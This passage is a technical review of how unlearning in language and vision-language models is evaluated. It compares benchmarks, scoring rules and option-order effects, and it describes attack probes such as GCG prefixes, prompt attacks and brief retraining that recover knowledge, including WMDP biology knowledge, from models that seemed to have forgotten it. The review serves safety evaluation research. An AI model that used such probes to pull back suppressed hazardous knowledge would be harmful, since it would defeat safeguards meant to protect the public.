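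Their evidence is a comparison of the four measures before and after gradient ascent on MLLMU-Bench. The last column applies the floor correction.

| Measure | Before | After | Raw fall | Fall above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 43.52% | 40.20% | 7.6% | 18% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.516 | 0.387 | 25.0% | 25% |
| Fact score | 5.20 | 3.83 | 26.3% | 33% |
| Cloze accuracy | 25.73% | 14.51% | 43.6% | 44% |

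The correction supports part of the argument. The fact score falls more than three times as much as accuracy before the correction and less than twice as much after it. But accuracy still falls least. The model kept 82% of its above-chance accuracy and only 56% of its cloze score. This remaining gap could support the view that the knowledge survived, since a model that recognises facts it can't produce would give figures like these.

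A model with damaged answering skills would also produce these results. If a model stops following the fill-in instruction, its cloze score can collapse even though it still has the facts. The appendix gives no retain-set figures for the four measures, so we can't make the comparison that revealed general damage in Liu and colleagues' results.

A large fall in a measure doesn't show that it is sensitive to knowledge, because gradient ascent does several things to a model besides removing facts. Chen and colleagues tested whether a measure can tell models that learned the profiles from models that never did, which is the more relevant kind of sensitivity. Cloze accuracy, which falls furthest in the POPS appendix, did this nearly as badly as multiple choice, with an AUC of 0.626 against 0.604.

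The 25% floor can't fully explain why multiple choice does poorly, because cloze items have no such floor and do almost as badly. The AUC also depends only on how a measure ranks the models, and subtracting 25 points from every score doesn't change the ranking. Poor learning before the test is a more likely cause, at least in part, because it would leave little difference for either measure to detect.

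If accuracy barely distinguishes a model that learned the facts from one that didn't, a small fall in accuracy after unlearning can't establish whether the facts survived.

Liu and colleagues also tested a case where the facts should have survived, in which they told the model not to give out personal information, apparently without changing its weights. With the 10% forget set, LLaVA's fact score on those people fell from 6.40 to 4.75, or 31% of its above-floor score. Corrected accuracy fell by 3% and cloze accuracy by 2%. The small fall in accuracy correctly reflected that the model still had the facts, while the fact score would have suggested forgetting. The comparison is slightly suspect, because the retain-set fact score hardly changed (5.44 to 5.43) even though the instruction names nobody, and in one printed example the model refuses a question about a retained person. Still, cloze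 accuracy barely changed under the instruction and fell by 22% after gradient ascent on the same forget set, so gradient ascent did more than make the model reluctant to answer.

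## Real people and landmarks: knowledge from pre-training

The models in the previous experiments had learned the facts about their fictitious people poorly, so multiple-choice accuracy had little room to fall. Models learn facts about many real people and places much better because these appear in the data for pre-training, the long first stage of training on material mostly from the web. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer relative of the model in the football experiments, picks the right option for 86% of text questions about real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. If unlearning removed those facts, accuracy could fall by about 60 points before reaching chance.

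Those questions come from GEMMU, a benchmark that Chew and colleagues published in October 2026.

### How GEMMU works

GEMMU covers 139 real concepts, each entirely in either the forget set or the retain set. A question either shows a photograph of the concept or gives its name in text. Both versions come as multiple choice, cloze and free generation, which Chew and colleagues score with ROUGE-L.

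Each concept has five training examples and ten test examples. The test examples use different photographs and reworded questions, and the multiple-choice ones can have new wrong options in a new order. Testing on new examples matters because models looked better at both forgetting and retaining on the examples used in unlearning, especially with photographs.

Chew and colleagues tested nine methods on Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Three of them are new here:

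- LLMU combines gradient ascent with training that pairs forget-set questions with unrelated answers.
- SCRUB trains the model to disagree with a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and to agree with it on the retain set.
- MANU switches off neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

They also tuned each method separately, choosing the settings with the largest difference between retain-set and forget-set scores on the training examples. This matters because a shared setting can decide which method wins. On LLaVA, RMU clearly beat KL minimisation at a learning rate of 0.00001, but KL minimisation won by a wide margin at 0.00005. For KL minimisation on Qwen, the best rate was the highest one tried, and the forget-set scores still hardly moved, so a higher rate might have worked.

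Nobody is going to repeat Qwen's pre-training without text about Berlin Cathedral, so there is no retrained reference model and the proper floor for accuracy is unknown. For some questions, it is well above 25%. For example, one question is which country Berlin Cathedral is in, with Belgium, the United States, Spain and Germany as the options. A model that retained no information about the cathedral could still choose Germany because Berlin is in the name.

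### A selective gap, and a damaged model

These are the test results for some of the text questions. ROUGE-L is multiplied by 100.

| Model and method | Forget: accuracy | Forget: cloze | Forget: ROUGE-L | Retain: accuracy | Retain: cloze | Retain: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before unlearning | 86.32% | 78.37% | 59.49 | 85.25% | 78.20% | 59.23 |
| Qwen, refusal training | 86.38% | 38.88% | 13.73 | 90.43% | 67.09% | 62.25 |
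| LLaVA, before unlearning | 79.89% | 70.92% | 70.47 | 80.00% | 65.79% | 68.81 |
| LLaVA, refusal training | 71.82% | 34.81% | 42.52 | 76.26% | 85.45% | 72.82 |
| LLaVA, NPO | 79.34% | 43.40% | 22.83 | 77.93% | 51.05% | 23.45 |
| LLaVA, KL minimisation | 30.81% | 14.52% | 18.24 | 79.31% | 70.96% | 70.42 |
| LLaVA, gradient difference | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00 | 69.29% | 87.52% | 81.50 |

Refusal training on Qwen gives the clearest case of leftover knowledge so far. The model fills in half as many forget-set blanks as before, and its ROUGE-L falls by 77%, yet it picks the right option exactly as often as it did. General damage can't explain this, because its free answers about the retained concepts are slightly better than before. (Its retain-set cloze score does fall by 11 points, so the refusals seem to have spread a little.)

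An insensitive test also can't explain why models still choose the correct answers after refusal training. SCRUB lowered Qwen's accuracy on the same forget-set questions to 41.22% and left retain-set accuracy at 87.04%, so the multiple-choice score falls when a method affects whatever the model uses to choose. Refusal training teaches the model a new reply but does little to change how much more likely it finds the old answer than the other options.

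On LLaVA, the gap after refusal training is smaller. Multiple-choice accuracy on the forget set, measured above the 25% expected from guessing, falls by 15%, while the cloze score falls by 51% and ROUGE-L by 40%. The gap is wider with photographs. LLaVA correctly fills in 6% of the forget-set blanks, down from 52%, but still picks the right option 61% of the time, down from 75%.

Qwen's results with photographs are much harder to interpret. Refusal training lowered its multiple-choice accuracy on the retain set from 86.69% to 53.84%, a bigger drop than on the forget set, even though it filled in more of the retain-set blanks than before. Perhaps it had learned to decline multiple-choice questions about photographs in general.

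NPO on LLaVA mostly damages the model's free answers in general, or at least changes their wording. ROUGE-L falls by two thirds on both the forget set and the retain set, while accuracy stays at 79%, so the gap between the two measures looks even larger than under refusal training. The cloze scores leave room for a small selective effect, since they fall by 39% on the forget set and 22% on the retain set. Gradient ascent and LLMU follow the same pattern on both models, and free answers get worse almost equally for the concepts to forget and the concepts to keep.

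KL minimisation on LLaVA shows that a gap isn't inevitable. Accuracy on the forget set falls nearly to chance, along with the other two scores, while the retain set is essentially untouched. This row comes closest to how a model without the facts would score. However, each figure averages four categories, so 30.81% could combine one category the method barely affected with another it pushed far below chance.

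### Accuracy below chance

After unlearning with gradient difference, LLaVA answered none of the text questions about forgotten concepts correctly. The multiple-choice examples that Chew and colleagues show all have four options, and a model guessing at random on 50 such questions would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all wrong.

The model may score zero because it still identifies the right answer and avoids it, or because its replies match none of the options and are marked wrong. Chew and colleagues don't say how they score invalid replies, but the ROUGE-L of 0.00 favours the second explanation. The printed reference answers are full sentences, and almost any fluent reply would share a "the" or a "was" with them. LLaVA apparently stopped producing usable text when a question named a forgotten concept, but still answered questions about retained ones.

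The test result therefore depends on how the tester reads the model's choice. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), like *The WMDP Benchmark*, compares only the model's scores for the letters A to D. This method always yields an answer, so refusals and gibberish can't reduce the test score to zero.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* separates the two explanations using the fictitious people of MLLMU-Bench. Its method trains Qwen3-VL-8B to admit ignorance and makes the specific words of the old answer less likely. The trained model scored 5.00% in the ordinary test. When the testers forced it to pick an option instead of refusing, it scored 15.83%, so a good part of the shortfall came from replies that chose nothing. When they then rotated the options so that each answer appeared once in every position, accuracy rose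 to 27.71%, which suggests that the rest of the shortfall came from the order of the options.

The same experiment measured where the right answer fell in the model's ranking of the four options. It came first 16% of the time, second 30%, third 30% and last 24%. If it had always come last, the model would have had what the paper calls "anti-knowledge", because picking its least likely option would always have given the right answer. As it was, even the best fixed rule, such as always picking the second-ranked option, would have been right only 30% of the time.

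GEMMU's ranking of methods does not account for this danger. Chew and colleagues rank methods by the average retain-set score minus the average forget-set score, so every point below chance counts as extra forgetting. Gradient difference, with its scores of zero, ranks first on LLaVA, and KL minimisation ranks third. They also used this formula to choose each method's settings, so the tuning favours settings that push forget-set scores below chance.

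### Forgetting a face without forgetting the person

An unlearned multimodal model can also fail to recall a fact when the question shows a photograph, yet still recall it when the question gives a name. Qwen's forget-set scores show that this gap is different from the one between choosing the right answer and stating it.

| Qwen3-VL-8B, forget set | Photo: accuracy | Photo: cloze | Photo: ROUGE-L | Text: accuracy | Text: cloze | Text: ROUGE-L |
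|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.82% | 82.61% | 42.11 | 86.32% | 78.37% | 59.49 |
| RMU | 2.48% | 1.66% | 4.02 | 83.91% | 76.88% | 59.22 |
| Refusal training | 65.17% | 7.83% | 2.66 | 86.38% | 38.88% | 13.73 |

After RMU, all three scores collapse for photographs but survive for names. Qwen can still state the facts in its own words when given the name, but when it sees only the picture, even listing the answer among the options doesn't help. It has lost the link from the picture to the facts. After refusal training, by contrast, the model is better at picking the answer than supplying it, for both photographs and names.

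Chew and colleagues call RMU, SCRUB and refusal training "association" removers because scores fall much further with photographs than with text. They call gradient ascent, NPO and several others "whole concept" removers because both scores fall. The first label needs some care for refusal training on Qwen, where the average fall of 38% for text combines an unchanged accuracy with a 77% fall in ROUGE-L. The second label is generous for NPO, which does about as much harm to the concepts it should keep.

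Whether removing the association counts as success depends on the purpose. *MMUnlearner* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes it the goal, defining a successfully unlearned model as one that fails to recognise the person in a picture but still answers text questions that name the person. The method uses gradient difference, but applies the forgetting part of the loss only to weights that matter at least as much for the photo questions to be forgotten as for the material to be kept. That material includes text questions about the same people.

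Someone who wants their personal data removed from a model would not consider it forgotten if the model still gave their address when a user typed their name. *PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the facts to disappear from answers to both photo and text questions. Gradient ascent on both the language model and the component that passes image information to it lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy from 78.0% to 9.6% with photographs, but only from 76.8% to 35.2% with text. Changing the language model alone lowered accuracy with photographs less, to 24.8%, and reduced the model's general score on MM-Bench from 75.1 to 48.8, compared with 71.1 when both parts were changed. Breaking the link to the image seems to make the model fail photo questions with less damage to its general performance.

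The kind of question used for unlearning also matters. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 real entities after unlearning on text alone or on text with photographs. After NPO on text, Qwen's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 49.8% on text questions but only from 82.6% to 71.0% on photo questions. After NPO with photographs, it fell to 45.2% on photo questions and 62.9% on text questions. Forgetting spread more from photo questions to text questions than the reverse, but it was incomplete in both directions.

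### Deleting some facts about a person: PPU-Bench

Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *PPU-Bench*, use 500 public figures whom the models already know from pre-training. GPT-5.4-mini sorted facts from their Wikipedia pages into basic, normal and sensitive ones and turned them into about 24,000 questions, half with a photograph and half with a name. There are three unlearning tasks:

- Complete unlearning targets everything about a person.
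- Selective unlearning targets only the sensitive facts.
- Personalised unlearning targets the facts that the person might plausibly want removed.

For the personalised task, three language models each wrote a deletion request in the person's voice, and a fact went into the forget set if at least two models selected it. When prompted to speak as Jimi Hendrix, GPT-5.4-mini selected nine of 24 facts for deletion and Claude Sonnet 4.5 selected six.

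Complete unlearning mostly broke the link between a person's photograph and the facts about them. With 30% of the people in the forget set, gradient difference lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on photo questions from 60.44% to 13.98%, while its accuracy on text questions rose from 59.97% to 62.28%. New photographs of the same people also brought some answers back. On Google's Gemma-3-12B, they raised the word overlap of the forget-set answers to about three and a half times its level after unlearning.

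The other two tasks require the model to forget some facts about each person and keep others, so it can't succeed just by failing to recognize the face. These tasks also produce gaps in both directions. The generation score is ROUGE-L recall, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Forget: accuracy | Forget: generation | Retain: accuracy | Retain: generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMUnlearner, personalised, photo | 62.48% → 67.85% | 0.625 → 0.197 | 61.19% → 67.42% | 0.742 → 0.630 |
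| MMUnlearner, personalised, text | 57.45% → 66.89% | 0.688 → 0.254 | 63.07% → 67.67% | 0.776 → 0.630 |
| MMUnlearner, selective, text | 60.20% → 31.01% | 0.691 → 0.505 | 62.29% → 63.51% | 0.780 → 0.788 |
| KL minimisation, selective, text | 60.20% → 45.30% | 0.691 → 0.643 | 62.29% → 63.08% | 0.780 → 0.778 |

In the personalised task with photographs, the MMUnlearner model loses more than two thirds of its generation score on the forget set but picks the right option more often than before. Its generation score on the retain set falls by only 15%, so the loss is largely selective. Accuracy rises on both sets, probably because the model has become better at handling the question format. The gap between generation and accuracy also depends on the model, since on Gemma the same method in the same task barely changed the generation score for photo questions (0.574 before and 0.580 after).

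KL minimisation shows the reverse pattern in the selective task. Accuracy on the forget set falls by 15 points while the free answers barely change, and results on the retain set stay the same. MMUnlearner also has a reversed gap in this task, although it has the largest ordinary gap of any method in the personalised task. The gap is therefore not a fixed property of an unlearning method.

The benchmark's answer options could produce a reversed gap even if the model's knowledge of the facts had not changed. Every multiple-choice question offers one right answer, two plausible wrong ones, and either "I don't know" or "None of the above". A model that has lost a fact would score 0% if it always chose the fourth option and about 33% if it always guessed among the other three. A model that still has the fact can also lose marks by becoming more cautious. KL minimisation might have made Qwen choose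 "I don't know" more often for sensitive facts, and counting those choices would show whether it did.

Even a high count wouldn't prove that the model recognised its own ignorance. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent often picked an "I don't know" option when it stayed in a fixed position. When its position varied, they picked it about as often as chance would predict, because they had learned to favour a position on the list.

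The free-answer score has the opposite weakness, because ROUGE-L can stay high when the fact is wrong, as in the earlier benchmarks. After KL minimisation in the selective task, Qwen recognised Marlon Brando in a photograph but denied that he had publicly supported "the Civil Rights Act of 1963". According to the reference answer, he took part in the March on Washington that year and supported civil rights causes. Guang and colleagues label the denial safe, but by my count of the shared words it still scores about 0.47.

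The same weakness affects how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if Qwen's original answer had a word-overlap score of at least 0.5, which they took as evidence that the model had learned the fact. A wrong answer with the right sentence pattern could still reach that score. Before unlearning, Qwen scored only 0.17 on the cloze versions of the selective task's text questions, so it may never have learned many of the answers.

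Guang and colleagues also tried to close the gap in the personalised task. Their addition to the loss compares a fact to forget, $f$, with a fact to keep about the same person, $r$:

$$\max(0,\; m - (\ell_f - \ell_r)).$$

Here $\ell$ is the fine-tuning loss on an answer, so it is higher for less probable answers. The penalty is zero once the loss on the answer to forget is at least $m$ higher than the loss on the answer to keep. Adding the penalty to MMUnlearner lowered Qwen's forget-set accuracy from 67.85% to 40.28% with photographs and from 66.89% to 31.48% with text. Retain-set accuracy fell by about three and six points, respectively. The penalty worked less well on Gemma, where forget-set accuracy was still 63.76% with photographs and 52.98% with text.

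### Do fine-tuned facts fade faster?

Chew and colleagues argue that benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts make unlearning look easier than it is. They compared real faces with fictitious people, and real landmarks with invented ones, using NPO with identical settings. The models lost the fine-tuned facts rapidly in the first pass through the data, while the pre-trained facts faded much more slowly on both models. The difference was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods had little effect and others broke the model.

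Their explanation is that fine-tuned facts are fairly isolated, and much of unlearning is fine-tuning in reverse. A fact from pre-training is tied to many others, so removing it disturbs them. They support this with a short proof. Suppose the score on the target facts has to fall by $\gamma$, and can change by at most $K$ for each unit of distance that the weights move. The weights must then move a distance $d$ of at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that such a move can improve the retained knowledge by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$ and carries a penalty of at least $\mu d^2/2$. As long as $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/(2K)$, the loss of retained knowledge is at least

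$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0.$$

For fine-tuned facts, they point out, the cost can be zero, because a developer could go back to the weights from before fine-tuning.

The proof adds less than it may seem to. Its penalty term already includes the assumption that pre-trained facts are entangled, and Chew and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption. The penalty for removing fine-tuned facts is zero, but it counts only damage to what the model knew before fine-tuning. In OFFSIDE and MLLMU-Bench, the model learns the retain set in the same fine-tuning run as the forget set, so returning it to its state before fine-tuning would erase both.

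Kawakami and colleagues found a much larger difference in performance loss. Unlearning fictitious people lowered LLaVA's MM-Bench score by at most about 10%, while unlearning 20 celebrities lowered it by more than 90%. But the two experiments may have differed in training method as well as in the source of the facts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, for the fictitious people, but they don't list it for the celebrities. If they updated the full model for the celebrities, that could account for some of the damage.

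Fine-tuned facts may also fade faster because the model never learned them well. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name people in photographs. It gave high probability to the names of 20 real public figures, but models fine-tuned on MLLMU-Bench or FIUBench, another set of fictitious people, gave low probability to the names they had supposedly memorised. The researchers then disrupted the model's processing of a question and restored it layer by layer. Restoring particular layers brought back the right name for the public figures, but no layers did so consistently for the FIUBench people.

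They attribute the weak learning to benchmarks that have too few questions about each person and almost never include the person's name in the questions. Without the name, the model has to learn who is in the picture and what is true of them at the same time. In their tests, recall improved as they raised the number of examples for one person from 20 towards 160, and it was best when about 70% of the questions included the name. It would be fairer to compare fine-tuned facts with pre-trained ones after training the model to recall the fine-tuned facts equally well.

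## Does a correct choice show that the model knows?

After refusal training, Qwen3-VL-8B filled in half as many blanks about the forget-set concepts but picked the right option exactly as often as before. This suggests that it still had the facts. *Unlearners Can Lie* states that, on WMDP's questions about dangerous knowledge, lower multiple-choice accuracy means stronger unlearning, and high accuracy suggests that the method failed to erase the information.

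A model can pick the right option without knowing the fact. The scoring rule may favour that option, the model may be biased towards its position in the list, or the wrong options may be easy to spot. Some tests for hidden knowledge may even supply the answer themselves. Researchers have controls for all of these problems, and the controls sometimes leave little of the original score.

### Scoring letters and scoring text

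Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare two common ways of reading a model's choice. Let $q$ be the question, $a_1$ to $a_4$ the answers, and $p$ a prompt that prints the question with the four answers labelled A to D. Letter scoring picks the most probable letter:

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell \mid p).$$

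Text scoring picks the answer whose words are most probable, averaged over its $|a|$ tokens:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|} \log \Pr(a \mid q).$$

Only letter scoring shows the model the options. Text scoring gives it the question alone and measures how likely it is to produce each answer. This is closer to free generation, although guessing still scores 25%.

The two can disagree about the same model. Suppose unlearning has made "Trieste" an unlikely reply to the question about where Marta Oduya grew up, and the model gives these probabilities:

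| | Genoa | Trieste | Bari | Naples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, with the list printed | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Answer text, without the list | 0.020 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Tokens in the answer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average log probability per token | −3.91 | −4.61 | −5.30 | −3.51 |

Trieste ranks first when the options are scored by letter, but Naples does when they are scored by text. Unlearning on free-form answers could easily produce this result, because it never trains the model on the letter B after a list of options.

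Dividing by length can also distort the scores. If "Trieste" took four tokens, with a probability of 0.0002 for the first and nearly 1 for each of the rest, its average log probability would be −2.13, and it would beat Naples despite being far less likely as a whole. So text scoring can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the fact.

Feng and colleagues tested versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, after unlearning on WMDP's biology questions. A little further training brought letter-scored accuracy back to about its original level, but text-scored accuracy did not recover in the same way, particularly after NPO. They also used Enhanced GCG, which automatically searches for a string of text that brings out the right answers when placed before each question. With such a string, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but 26.3% when they checked the model's generated answers.

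They conclude that the letter score may overstate what the model knows, but the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. A score of 26.3% is about chance if the model is choosing among four texts, but they describe open-ended generation, where guessing would earn almost nothing. If so, the model still produced a fair number of the answers in its own words.

In another experiment, researchers searched for the shortest string that would make a model give the right answer, using three definitions of "right". When the right letter only had to score higher than the other three letters, RMU and NPO barely reduced the success rate. When it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, both reduced the success rate a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate and NPO increased it. Apparently, the unlearned models had become less likely to reply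 with any letter but still ranked the letters much as before.

If unlearned models often reply with something other than a letter, they might be hiding correct answers behind badly formatted ones. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, checked this for eight unlearning methods by comparing the accuracy of the model's actual output with the accuracy of its highest-scoring letter. Only 40% of replies after RMU were a bare A, B, C or D, compared with 90% after another method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). About 40% of RMU's well-formed replies were right. Jang and colleagues gave all other replies the 25% that guessing would earn, so the overall accuracy was roughly

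$$0.4 \times 40\% + 0.6 \times 25\% = 31\%.$$

ELM also scored about 30%. If RMU's badly formatted replies had hidden correct choices, accuracy based on the letter probabilities would have been well above 31%. But the two accuracies were strongly correlated across the methods. Formatting therefore seems to hide little in this test, though RMU's higher accuracy on well-formed replies suggests that RMU didn't remove all the knowledge.

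Letter scoring also has the opposite problem, because it forces a choice from a model that might otherwise decline to answer. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to WMDP's biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and scored the options by their text. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% after RMU and 94.2% after NPO. However, the NPO model's free answers were often gibberish, and training that makes biology text unlikely would leave the apology as the most likely option.

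A more basic problem with scoring generated replies is that a lenient rule can credit wrong answers. Khan and colleagues tested a rule that counts a reply as correct if the right letter appears anywhere in it. They removed the options from the prompt, as some researchers do, and graded an ordinary LLaVA model twice, against the right letter and against a wrong one for the same question. It scored 87% and 84%, so the rule barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Even with the options printed, the rule gave one NPO model 90% instead of 67%, because its replies listed several letters. Grading against a deliberately wrong answer as well takes little effort, and if the score for the right answer is clearly higher, that score at least has something to do with the right option.

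### The order of the options

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a small model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, answering a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The model chose A when A was "heat", and it still chose A when the testers moved "heat" to B, C and D. A test that used only the original order would have marked it correct. The model did have some knowledge of the answer, because "heat" still got 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability shared among the options in the other three orders. The decision was fairly close, and the preference for A settled it.

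Some models change their answers more often than others when the options are reordered. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in questions from the American law school admission test. The strongest models changed 0.5% to 6.2% of their answers, while small ones changed 25% to 30%. The small models' overall accuracy hardly changed, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Most unlearning experiments use small models, so a single correct choice from one of them is weak evidence that it knows that fact.

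However, a preference for one position can't explain a high average. If the right answers are spread evenly across four positions, a model that always picks A scores 25%. Position preferences pull accuracy towards chance, so they are more likely to hide knowledge than to give a false appearance of it. The exception is a model trained on the test questions with the options in a fixed order, since it may have memorised which letter to give.

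Khan and colleagues found much of this. They fine-tuned their models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from either MM-Bench or ScienceQA (a set of school science questions) and put 100 of them in the forget set. Before any unlearning, LLaVA answered 99% of the MM-Bench forget set correctly. When they rotated the options so that every answer got a new letter, LLaVA's score fell to 88%, while the retrained reference model's score didn't change. For LLaVA and a related model, BakLLaVA, the lead over the reference model shrank from 18–21 percentage points to 5–11.

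So they trained LLaVA again, showing it each question with the answers in four different orders. Its lead was now 14 points even in a reversed order it had never trained on, which suggests it had learned the content of the answers. They made 36 unlearned models from this one, in addition to the 234 in their main study. For each model, they took the forget-set questions it missed in the original order and counted how many it got right in every other order they tried. The table also includes the models from the main study, which had trained on only one order.

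| Model and training | Benchmark | Unlearned models | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, four orders | ScienceQA | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA, four orders | MM-Bench | 9% | 7% |
| LLaVA, one order | ScienceQA | 23% | 17% |
| LLaVA, one order | MM-Bench | 13% | 26% |
| BakLLaVA, one order | ScienceQA | 26% | 26% |
| BakLLaVA, one order | MM-Bench | 16% | 10% |
| Qwen, one order | MM-Bench | 4% | 0% |

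The first row is their evidence that unlearning suppressed answers without removing the knowledge behind them. The fifth row shows why they needed a reference model that had never trained on the forget set. The unlearned BakLLaVA recovered 26% of its missed questions, slightly more than the unlearned LLaVA's 25%, but the reference model also recovered 26%. Without that comparison, both unlearned models would appear to have leftover knowledge. Khan and colleagues report no sign of hidden knowledge in the main study.

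The contrast between 25% and 6% is uncertain because the 6% is based on only 18 questions. The reference answered 82 of the 100 ScienceQA questions correctly and recovered one of the 18 it missed. A 95% confidence interval for its recovery rate extends to about 27%, which is above the 25%.

The two rates also cover different questions. The reference missed only questions that it couldn't work out from general ability. The unlearned models missed some of those, plus others that the reference could answer without ever having trained on them. Getting the second kind right in a new order doesn't require any leftover knowledge. (The same mismatch exists on MM-Bench, where the two rates were nearly equal, so it doesn't always produce a gap.)

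ScienceQA also includes questions with only two options, which can be reordered in only one way. A damaged model that always answered A would miss such a question when the right answer was B, then "recover" it after the swap. Counting only questions that have at least three options and that the reference gets wrong would deal with both problems.

### Questions that models answer from the options alone

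Reordering the options doesn't stop models from picking out a right answer that stands out wherever it appears. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* confirms this for legal questions. When models saw the options without the question, their average accuracy with the right answer placed in each of the four positions stayed within 2.2 percentage points of their accuracy in the original order.

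The control is to remove the question and test the model on the answer choices alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with four open models on three widely used benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common letter. The largest lead was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage. The model scored 58.5% without seeing the passage. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so LLaMA-2 may have recognized the right ones by their style.

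They then tried to find out how the models did it:

- To test for memorised answer letters, they printed the right answer under all four letters, left the options blank, or removed them. The models hardly ever beat the baseline.
- To test whether some options simply look true, they had the models judge each option separately. If a model accepted $n$ options, including the right one, it scored $1/n$. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong ones and 0.25 if it accepted none. On two of the benchmarks, this did worse than showing all four together, so the models were also comparing the options with each other.
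- To test whether models could reconstruct the missing question, they asked them to guess it and then answer their own version. This worked about as well as showing the options alone. They examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 reached the right answer through a question that one of the options could answer, and in 42% of them its question had the same meaning as the original.

The last result complicates the use of this control, because a model that works out the unseen question from the options and then answers it is using knowledge. Other models don't need to work out the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model with only about 500 million weights, on the options alone. DeBERTa did about as well on several benchmarks as a much larger model trained the same way, but it could not learn to do this on benchmarks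 with ten options.

WMDP's biology questions have the same weakness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. Three open models given only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its reported knowledge cutoff is before WMDP's release.

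All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, and O'Brien and colleagues classed these as shortcut questions. The other 868 make up their "robust" set. Their "cloze" version has 1,076 questions and leaves out those that make sense only with the options in view, such as any with "all of the above" as an answer. It uses text scoring, so chance is 25%, and it isn't a fill-in-the-blank test despite its name.

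They could check these sets against models that had never learned most of the material. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all their data and others on data with documents about dangerous biology filtered out. The strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, or about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

| WMDP biology questions | Trained on everything | Trained on filtered data | Difference |
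|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 points |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 24.2 points |
| 868 robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 8.5 points |
| 1,076 cloze questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 11.9 points |

Most of the filtered model's apparent knowledge of dangerous biology came from the multiple-choice format, perhaps combined with ordinary biology that helped it eliminate options. It scores 39.9% on the full set but is at chance on the cloze version, where it can't compare the options.

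The result for the shortcut questions is odder, because filtering the training data made more difference there than anywhere else. It should have made little difference if models answered them purely by exploiting the options. With a weaker filter, the difference was still 17 points, compared with 9 on the robust questions. Presumably, models that know some of the biology find many of these questions easy and can recognise the right answer even without seeing the question. Discarding these questions therefore removes real evidence of knowledge along with the shortcuts.

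*BenchMarker* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models were much more accurate on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on questions its detector had flagged as containing shortcuts. So the fact that a model can answer a question from the options alone is a poor reason, by itself, to discard it. Reporting the options-only score next to the ordinary one keeps the evidence from such questions and shows how much of the ordinary score might come from the options.

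O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether the filtered model was just less used to multiple choice. They trained models on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice examples, after removing any that contained the blocked biology terms. Accuracy on the robust set rose by about two points for both the unfiltered model and a model trained on filtered data, so unfamiliarity with the format couldn't explain the difference between them.

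### When the test supplies the answer

Researchers often look for hidden knowledge in an unlearned model by, for example, training it a little more or adding text to the prompt, and then checking whether its accuracy comes back. Feng and colleagues warn that these methods can give the model new information as well as bring out what it already had.

They illustrate the point with an earlier experiment in which a prefix of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 55%. The test has just under 1,300 questions with four options each. Specifying the right answers to 55% of them takes about

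$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a string of 100 can carry up to

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

In principle, then, the prefix could contain all the answers that the model seemed to recover.

The prefix probably didn't supply the answers, even though the calculation shows that it has enough room for them. The search for the prefix used fewer than ten questions, and a string can't contain the answers to hundreds of others that had no part in producing it. It could instead carry a general hint, such as a push towards longer answers, or undo whatever stopped the model from using its knowledge.

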